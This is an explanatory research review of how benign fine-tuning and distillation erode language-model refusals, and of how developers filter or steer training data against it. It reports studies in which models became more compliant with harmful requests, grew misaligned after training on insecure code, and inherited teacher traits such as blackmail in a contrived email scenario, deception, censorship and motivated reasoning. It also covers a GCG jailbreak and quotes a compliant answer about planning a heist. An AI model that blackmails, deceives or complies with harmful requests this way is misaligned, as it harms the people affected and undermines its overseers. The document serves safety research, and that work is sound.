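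The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, it began its answer with "1. Plan the heist". A separate copy of the original model, given the same amount of training on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, still refused.

Cao and colleagues also ran a stronger test of whether the models still recognised harm. On each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

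At the last token of the request, the probe's AUC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the model starts its answer, the scores of harmful requests had drifted towards those of harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this later token when used with its original threshold, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The models with the largest drift also tended to have the largest rise in compliance.

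A probe can only show that information is present in a model, so this result doesn't prove that the drift causes the compliance. But it fits with *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route by which a model turns its safety training into a refusal, and notes that the damage can peak after as few as 100 examples.

Training on Alpaca raised harmful compliance in all 21 main runs that used it, by a median of 22 points, while training on GSM8K raised it in only one of the eight models. Mathematics as a topic therefore seems unlikely to explain the results on reasoning models. Unlike GSM8K, their training data contains long traces that work towards an answer, which may teach a model to keep going until it has one.

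### How large is the effect in reasoning models?

Other groups have measured smaller increases than Yong and Bach did. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples with long traces. On 300 harmful prompts, the harmful compliance rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

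Yong and Bach's s1.1-7B started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 80.2% with a tenth as many training examples. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since Zhu and colleagues counted an answer only if it fulfilled the request. The training data and test prompts also differed.

Zhu and colleagues looked for models that became less safe but kept their reasoning ability. They did not find this combination in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, and Ministral's harmful compliance did not rise at all. In the two Qwen models that did become less safe, a probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, worked before training but afterwards did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

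*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3's answers with reasoning switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace at inference time. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, though the smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, could be due to chance.

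They also compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, one trained to reason at length and one not. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the prompts and the other version to 3.9%. The two versions had different training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a reasoning model can have a rate of unsafe answers far below 60%. The very large increases may be typical of models like s1.1, whose developers trained for reasoning ability alone.

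Greater compliance may also partly explain why some Qwen3 models became less safe after training on SafeChain. More than half of SafeChain's examples are helpful answers to harmless prompts, and Cao and colleagues weakened refusals with only 1,600 such examples. However, SafeChain also contains safe responses to harmful prompts, which should have worked against this effect.

### Choosing examples by their effect on the model

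A developer might still be able to find the examples that do the most damage, by looking at how each one changes the model instead of what it says. The usual tool is the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change the weights. Suppose a developer takes one small training step on example *z*, with learning rate $\eta$, and the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss $\ell$ on some other example $z'$ then falls by approximately

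$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx \eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

A lower loss means the model assigns the example a higher probability. If $z'$ is a harmful answer and the inner product on the right is large, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely, even if $z$ is about unit conversion.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to select the worst examples from harmless datasets. They averaged the gradients of ten harmful requests with harmful answers to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, and those of the same requests with safe answers to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. They then ranked each harmless example by

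$$\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of them. The table shows the percentage it complied with after fine-tuning on examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar dataset. The last row gives results for a simpler method that picks the examples whose activations most resemble those of harmful examples.

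| 100 harmless examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Selected by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Selected by activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as harmful ones.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists. Harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the content had hardly changed and nothing about a list would lead a safety classifier to reject it. One explanation the researchers suggest is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response. A model trained on many answers that start with "1." may be less likely to start with an apology. Cao and colleagues' bank robbery example fits this explanation.

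Training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised harmful compliance to 41.0% in a study by He and colleagues, but Cao and colleagues saw little effect from GSM8K in most of their newer models. A list of dangerous topics or formats made for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Removing the worst fifth of a large dataset

Calculating gradients for a full training set used to take too much compute. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues published a method that needs less compute and applied it to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. The method has four steps.

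1. Compute each example's gradient in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, using only its last four blocks of layers.
2. Compress the gradient at each layer $\ell$ to a 32-by-32 matrix by random projection, and then to two vectors of 32 numbers, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$, whose product approximates the matrix.
3. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, and group these into clusters.
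4. Score every training example by its similarity to the clusters, and remove the 20% with the highest scores.

The similarity between a training example *a* and an unsafe response *b* is

$$s(a,b)=\sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(a)^\top u_\ell(b)\big)\big(v_\ell(a)^\top v_\ell(b)\big)$$

This equals the inner product of the two compressed gradients, but requires storing only 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

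Reddy and colleagues called the remaining data SafeTulu and trained four models on it. For comparison, they also removed 20% of Tulu 3 at random, 20% using He and colleagues' method, and the 20% that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe based on the text. They tested the trained models with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model is more likely to comply. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

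| Model | No filter | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

On the three small models, the judge made almost no difference, while SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 7 to 11 points. The judge did better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but removing examples at random achieved two thirds of that reduction. SafeTulu had little effect on most tests of general ability. SafeTulu's advantage was smaller against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, where the rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for the Qwen model and from 47.0% to 43.3% for the Olmo model.

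Even after gradient filtering, between 30% and 41% of the GCG attacks succeeded against the three small models. It's also uncertain how far the results apply to reasoning models, because none of the four models was trained to write long traces, and both tests used attacks, whereas self-jailbreaking happens on plain requests. A gradient filter might reduce the general rise in compliance that seems to precede self-jailbreaking, but testing that would require training a reasoning model on the filtered data.

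Both filters also removed a lot of Tulu 3's own safety training data. The gradient filter dropped 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak and the judge dropped 32.8%. The removed examples included plain refusals. Exempting refusals from either filter might improve the results.

### Filtering by compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, avoid gradients and measure compliance directly. Like Yong and Bach, they extract a compliance direction *v* from a model's activations, in this case by comparing harmful answers with refusals to the same requests. They then score each training example by

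$$\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $h(y')$ is the average activation over the training response, and $h(y)$ is the average over the response the model would have written itself. A high score means the example would pull the model towards compliance. If the training response is the model's own, the score is zero, so by this measure self-distillation should do little to make a model more compliant. To save time, Zhang and colleagues approximate $h(y)$ with the activation at the end of the prompt.

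They took 10,000 examples from each of Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows harmful compliance rates, in percent, on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no filter | Fine-tuned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
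| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

The filter helped every time, and on this benchmark it beat the four other methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. But five of the six filtered models were still far less safe than the originals, so the data outside the worst fifth evidently does damage too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the combined effect of all the examples, each of which adds a little compliance. The Dolly results support this view, since training on 1,000 random examples instead of 10,000 gave much lower compliance rates, between 21.5% and 37.0%. The Alpaca results fit less well, since Llama 3 was less safe after 1,000 random examples than after 10,000.

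Much stricter selection can preserve safety. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on only the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, its harmful compliance rate was 2.0%, lower than before fine-tuning. These examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage, with short answers. A developer who wanted a model to brainstorm or answer open-ended questions would lose the relevant training data. Training on short answers may also teach a model to say less in response to a harmful request without making it better at refusing.

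Zhang and colleagues also ranked the examples by how likely Llama Guard 3 rated each one to be unsafe. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples rated safest produced a harmful compliance rate of 66.75%, compared with 37.0% for random ones. The Dolly examples rated safest also led to more harmful compliance than random ones in the other two models. On Alpaca, the examples rated safest led to less harmful compliance than random ones in both Llama models and about the same in Qwen. The guard was not designed to rank harmless examples, and its scores for them probably reflect small differences in style. Still, the Dolly result is a reason not to lower the guard's threshold in the hope of removing data that weakens refusals.

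Different methods identify different kinds of examples as damaging. Zhang and colleagues found that high-risk responses were longer and more open-ended. Reddy and colleagues found that removed examples were often direct answers, simple coding tasks or records of failed Python code, and were clearly shorter than the kept ones in about half of the main subsets. He and colleagues found that damaging examples included lists and maths. All three descriptions may be correct, since the datasets and models differ, but they don't give developers a general rule for recognising damaging text. "Harmless" is also a loose description of some of this data, since one high-risk Dolly example explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

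### Insecure code and bad advice

Some training data falls between harmful and harmless. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

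Insecure code contains no violent or hateful text, so a safety classifier that checks for the usual harms could easily let it through. A security expert could still see what was wrong with the code, but even an expert could not see anything wrong with the data through which a student model can inherit a teacher model's traits.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link the code to the bad behaviour. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. For a Mistral model, the insecure example had the higher similarity in 86.5% of random pairs. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The method also needs harmful answers from a model that is already misaligned, so it may be more useful for tracing the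 cause of a problem than for preventing one.

Emergent misalignment can also come from data that a guard catches. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice on subjects such as careers and cars. WildGuard labelled them all unsafe, so an ordinary filter would have removed the whole dataset. When the researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998).

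WildGuard was less good at ranking the bad examples by how much damage they did. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. Removing the 20% with the most influence, as estimated from gradients, lowered the rate to about 40%.

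That is still a small gain for removing a fifth of the data, and training on a random 5% of the examples produced the full effect. When most of a dataset is bad, a developer gains far more by rejecting all of it, as the guard would, than by ranking its examples. The influence scores also worked best on the model that produced them. Reddy and colleagues' scores from one small Qwen model also worked on Llama and Olmo, but a developer filtering data for a different model would have reason to check that the scores transfer.

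## Why can a student inherit a teacher's behaviour after the examples are removed?

Even after every response that shows an unwanted behaviour is deleted, a student can pick up the behaviour from the thousands of other responses by the same teacher. Researchers call a behaviour passed on in this way a hereditary trait. They are fairly confident that replacing the deleted responses with better ones reduces the transfer, but they are less sure why deletion alone fails.

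Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the most detailed test in June 2026. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first was negative emotion, which they tested by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and having an AI grader rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The second was date confusion. They gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and counted how often its reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The third was blackmail, in a contrived scenario where an AI agent reading company emails learns of an affair it could use as leverage.

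### Changing the teacher

The researchers chose 10,000 prompts at random from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original data, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 generated the other three.

Blackmail and date confusion appeared when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on Olmo's. The student and the prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the responses. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses also tended to score high or low where their teachers did. But students doubted the date less often than their teachers did, and blackmailed more often.

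A student might fail to blackmail because it doesn't notice the opportunity, and Olmo almost never noticed it. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed slightly less often than the other students. But it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice, so a lack of ability does not fully explain its low score.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's training prompts to Olmo's, and hardly depended on which model wrote the responses.

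### Dropping a prompt or replacing its response

Suppose a developer suspects that 540 role-play examples are teaching a student to blackmail. Dropping them leaves 9,460 examples, all written by the same teacher, and none shows the student how else to behave in a role-play. The developer could instead replace the responses by having a different model answer the same 540 prompts, which would show the student another way to behave.

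A safety filter only removes examples. Sampling again until the classifier accepts a response doesn't count as replacement in this sense, because the new response still comes from the same teacher.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two on selected groups of prompts. For blackmail they chose the 540 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's response involved role-play. For date confusion they chose the 734 where either response mentioned a date. The same pattern held for both traits:

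| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo's | No |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's | Yes |

The first and third rows show that 5% to 7% of the responses determined whether the student acquired the trait. In the last row, the one relevant to filtering, dropping the prompts with the most influential responses had almost no effect, because the rest of Gemini's responses were enough to produce the trait.

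The student also learned to blackmail from other parts of the data. In one run, Gemini wrote the responses to only 89 prompts, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and Olmo wrote the rest. At least one of the two models had refused each of the 89 prompts. The student blackmailed more often, even though Gemini's responses made up less than 1% of the data. Many of them were presumably refusals, which a guard should accept.

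When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, whereas a small share was enough to produce blackmail.

### The same result with open models

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes a replication by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed from open teacher models to open student models. The replication used 20,000 prompts from the same kind of Olmo data, and the teachers and students came from different model families.

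The blackmail runs had reasoning switched on in both training and testing. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed almost every time. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model from Nvidia.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.7 |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8 |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7 |

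Three training runs on the full data gave rates between 21% and 31%, so the first two trained versions are indistinguishable. The last version's rate is clearly lower but still well above the 2% rate of Qwen3.5-9B itself, so replacing the role-play responses removed most but not all of the inherited behaviour.

Blackmail did not transfer to every student. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained on Gemma's responses blackmailed in 0% to 1% of tests, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so in at most about 3%. The Llama model was probably too weak to follow the scenario, but the Qwen model did engage with it, so its result is harder to explain.

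In the censorship runs, reasoning was switched off and the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, a Llama 3.2 base model, denied about 1% before training. After training on Qwen's responses, excluding every response flagged as China-sensitive, it denied about 35%.

The filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 responses, so it had almost nothing to remove. Adding examples worked much better. When the training data included 660 extra prompts about China, answered honestly by another model, the student denied only about 5% of the facts. It denied 48% when Qwen answered the same prompts. The honest answers made up about 3% of the enlarged dataset.

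### Mild examples that the filter misses

The simplest explanation is that some of the remaining responses show the trait too faintly for a filter to detect, and the student generalises from them. The Google DeepMind researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play roles, so a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. A filter for threats would not remove other role-play, such as a story told in a pirate's voice. In the censorship experiment, early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may carry the trait, and a filter for China-related topics would not remove that content.

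If this explanation is right, a stricter filter should help. The replication tested this on negative emotion with reasoning switched off, using Gemma 3 27B as the teacher and a Qwen base model as the student. The first filter dropped every response that a judge rated at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion, which removed 1,011 of the 20,000 responses. The second ran the judge three times and dropped every response flagged in any run, which removed 1,988. The student's average emotion score was 0.68 with the first filter and 0.63 with the second, a difference within the variation between runs. Both students remained more negative than one trained on a Llama model's responses.

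The result does not rule out mild examples, but they would have to be milder than 1 out of 10. By that standard, almost any response by this teacher would count as a mild example.

### Subliminal learning

A second explanation is that a student can pick up the behaviour from text that contains no trace of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

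The researchers also tested reasoning traces, in an experiment that resembles safety filtering. They trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and had it solve school maths problems with its reasoning written out. Then they discarded wrong answers and any trace that a judge model labelled misaligned. A student trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, much more often than students of ordinary teachers did.

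A short calculation shows why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Call those weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+d$, where $d$ is a small change that includes the trait. For an input *x*, let $J$ be the matrix of how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^\top Jd$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

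$$\langle \eta J^\top Jd,\; d\rangle=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever *x* is about. Imitating the teacher on maths therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them, and the student may pick up some of the trait. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the calculation gives a reason to expect some transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

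Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two had different base models. It is therefore a poor explanation for the hereditary traits, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights and the open replication deliberately paired different families. It also can't easily explain why several Qwen3 models ended up about as harmful as SafeChain's teacher, a much larger model from another family.

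This effect could matter in self-distillation. If a model trains on its own ordinary responses, $d$ is zero and there is nothing to inherit. But refusal steering makes the teacher behave differently from the student. The effect might then be useful, because the student could pick up some of the teacher's added caution from harmless-looking wording.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that auditing the text would not catch a subliminal signal. But the effect is fragile and easy to overstate. According to *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, fine-tuning on any data is likely to change a model's answers to questions such as "What is your favorite tree?", and experimenters may be tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer.

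### A persona inferred from the data

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. According to the persona account, fine-tuning mostly teaches it which character to be. If the teacher's responses fit a character that would also blackmail, the student may adopt the whole character even after the blackmail examples are removed, because many of the remaining responses still fit that character.

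Rosser and Lee provide some support in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used an AI judge, classifiers on the model's activations and gradient tracing to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

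For most behaviours, filtering out examples of the behaviour worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping the bold markers out of every document did not reduce the share of answers containing bold type.

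Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours, though some less strongly. Coding problems seem unlikely to make a model discuss politics in a particular way unless it already had an assistant character that almost any chat data would bring out. OLMo 3 probably had one, because an earlier stage of its training included instructions and reasoning traces. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from a version without that stage.

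Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the persona account. The Google DeepMind researchers argue that a single "Gemini-ness" should have made the three traits they studied rise and fall together, but they did not. The open replication tested whether the Qwen student was negative because it thought it was Gemma. Removing every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it stayed just as negative. A persona that doesn't depend on the model's name could still be involved.

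### Gaps in the prompts

Training data can also fail to cover a situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This explanation fits negative emotion best, because the prompts affected it more than the teacher did. Ordinary Olmo prompts may contain too few long arguments with a dissatisfied user to teach a model how to handle one. A filter can't fix this because it can't add the missing examples.

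Gaps in the training data can't account for blackmail or date confusion on their own, because training on Olmo's responses to the same prompts produced neither. But dropping prompts creates new gaps, and the student seems to fill them with behaviour learned from the teacher's responses to similar prompts. Replacing the responses avoids this, whether the trait is passed on through faint examples or through a persona. That may be why replacement worked in both studies, even though neither established the cause.

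The same reasoning may partly explain why WJ-40K, which pairs SafeChain's prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, made students so much safer than SafeChain did. Using WJ-40K amounts to replacing all of SafeChain's responses, though it also leaves out the reasoning traces.

### Judging examples one at a time

A filter that judges each response separately works well if the behaviour has a clear source. Rosser and Lee tested this by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. When an AI judge chose the 6,000 to remove, 5,837 of them were financial advice, and the rate fell to zero even though 163 risky examples remained.

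The problem is harder if the behaviour comes from the dataset as a whole. Rosser and colleagues make this point about distillation, where the signal may be subtle and spread over many documents. Suppose, as a rough model, that each of 20,000 responses pushes the student slightly towards a trait and the pushes add up. If a classifier removes 4 responses that each push 100 times as hard as an ordinary one, the total push falls by only about 2%. A stronger classifier would help little, because no other single response has enough effect to be worth removing.

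Other research points to the same limit. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples with little effect alone can act differently as part of a mixture.

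### Does this extend to harmful compliance?

We can only infer that a student would inherit a teacher's tendency to answer harmful requests after a guard had removed the harmful answers, because the evidence concerns blackmail, date confusion, gloominess and political censorship. Harmful compliance means doing what a user asks, whereas a model blackmails on its own initiative, and censorship is closer to refusing.

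*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the inference and comes closest to testing it directly. The researchers used two ordinary chat models as teachers, steered them by varying amounts, and trained students on benign data only. They then tested the students on 100 requests for harmful content from JailbreakBench. The transfer ratio, which measures how much of the teacher's altered behaviour reached the student, was as high as 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama 2 it was 0.25 to 0.32, and only after the steering passed a threshold. These teachers were artificially steered and did not write long traces, so the ratios may be quite different for a reasoning model that became compliant through normal training.

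Refusal may be easier to control than most traits. It was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by filtering. Training on coding problems alone did not produce it, but adding the removed documents to the coding data brought it back. Refusal therefore seems to depend on specific examples. Developers may be able to control it by choosing those examples carefully, but a filter that discards refusals by mistake will weaken it. The experiment only removed examples that taught refusal, so it doesn't show that removing harmful answers makes a compliant model refuse. A model may comply by default unless it has been taught to refuse.

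The clearest contrary result comes from *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), in which researchers at the company CTGT trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They measured censorship with pairs of matched questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers were 45.5 points more censored for the Chinese topic. The student's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, so there was no sign of transfer.

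CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, since it promotes its own distilled finance models on the same page. However, it published the test questions, judging instructions and models, so others can check the work. The result also conflicts with the open replication less directly than it might seem to. CTGT's student had already been through full chat training and was then trained only on financial data, while the student that became censored was a small base model trained on general prompts. Either difference could explain the different outcomes. A developer who needs one narrow skill from a teacher probably takes less risk than one who trains a base model on the teacher's responses to everything.

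The trait closest to self-jailbreaking is motivated reasoning, in which a model looks for arguments for an option it already tends to choose. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used a Qwen3.5-9B teacher that had learned in training to prefer gambles and sometimes rationalised choosing them. Students learned from both its reasoning and its answers. They could learn to rationalise breaking a rule even from a dataset containing only dilemmas in which either option was allowed, so that no answer could break a rule.

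The trait also passed to Gemma 4 12B and the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, which come from other families, so the transfer doesn't seem to need shared starting weights. A reader looking for the slanted reasoning may well have been able to see it in the traces. A guard that checks for harmful content would have had no basis for flagging it, because choosing a permitted gamble harms nobody.

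## What changes when the training data shapes the reasoning?

If a student can learn slanted reasoning from a teacher's traces, it may be able to learn careful reasoning the same way. Several research groups have tried to teach careful reasoning by adding text to harmful prompts while a model generates the training data. The added text leads the model to reason about the harm in a way it otherwise rarely would, whereas a safety filter can only select among the responses a model already gives.

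### One harmful prompt, two kinds of data

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details. A reasoning model without further safety training plans the email in its trace, then writes a polished version. Suppose the model does this 95% of the time and otherwise refuses.

A developer who relies on selection samples responses and passes them to a guard. With one sample, the prompt will probably drop out of the dataset. Repeated sampling eventually produces a refusal, but it comes with whatever trace the model wrote. A guard would pass the refusal whether the trace explains that the email would defraud someone or concludes that the user hasn't named a bank and has given too little information.

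To get better reasoning, a developer first adds text to the prompt, such as an instruction to refuse or a written policy on personal data. The model then writes a trace that identifies the request as an attempt to get financial information by deception, and refuses for that reason. The developer deletes the added text and trains a student model on the request, the trace and the refusal, so the student practises recognising the fraud from the request alone.

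In terms of probabilities, a filter multiplies every accepted response by the same factor, $1/\alpha(x)$. An added instruction $I$ multiplies each response *y* by its own factor:

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y\mid I,x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This factor can be large for a well-reasoned refusal and close to zero for a harmful email.

The invented model from earlier refuses 15% of the time, offers a legitimate alternative 5% of the time and gives harmful instructions 80% of the time. Suppose the added instruction changes these shares to 90%, 2% and 8%. With a perfect guard, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 92%. Refusals make up 98% of the filtered data and alternatives 2%, compared with 75% and 25% without the instruction. The instruction makes usable data much easier to get but removes most of the helpful alternatives.

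Lee and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of distortion. Let *V* be the variance of $w(y)$ over the accepted responses, divided by the square of its mean. Once both are filtered, the steered target is at most $\log(1+V)$ nats from the unsteered one. In the example, *V* is about 0.28, so the limit is about 0.25 nats, which is small compared with the 1.61 nats from filtering. If *V* were zero, steering would only reduce the amount of sampling the developer needs, because the accepted responses would have the same distribution as before. Any improvement in the reasoning behind accepted responses therefore requires some distortion.

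### Refusal steering

In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues add a very simple instruction.

1. For each harmful prompt, put this text in front: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. Sample one response from a frozen copy of the student. For harmless prompts, sample without the instruction.
3. Drop any response that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe.
4. Delete the instruction and fine-tune the student on the remaining pairs.

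The developer can't leave the instruction in place after deployment, because it only applies to prompts that somebody has already labelled as harmful. Training without it makes the student rely on the prompt itself. The student still has to learn which requests to refuse, even if a steered trace only justifies a verdict the model was given, because the dataset also contains harmless prompts with helpful answers.

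The method assumes that a model can recognise harmful requests even when it complies with them. Yong and Bach's classification test supports this, since reasoning models that complied with most harmful prompts also labelled nearly all of them unsafe. Lee and colleagues warn that steering may fail on a base model with no earlier safety training.

The table shows harmful compliance rates, in percent, before and after ThinkSafe, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

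| Student | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.44 → 40.37 | 66.45 → 33.87 | 52.80 → 37.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.66 → 28.74 | 36.10 → 9.58 | 51.10 → 29.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21 → 9.63 | 8.31 → 0.32 | 43.00 → 7.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 9.14 | 4.47 → 0.32 | 38.35 → 7.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.90 → 6.31 | 3.19 → 0.00 | 35.05 → 3.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.71 → 10.47 | 5.11 → 0.32 | 36.45 → 7.15 |
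| R1-1.5B | 67.28 → 52.99 | 82.11 → 74.12 | 51.55 → 40.50 |
| R1-7B | 56.98 → 40.20 | 63.58 → 41.85 | 53.15 → 35.40 |
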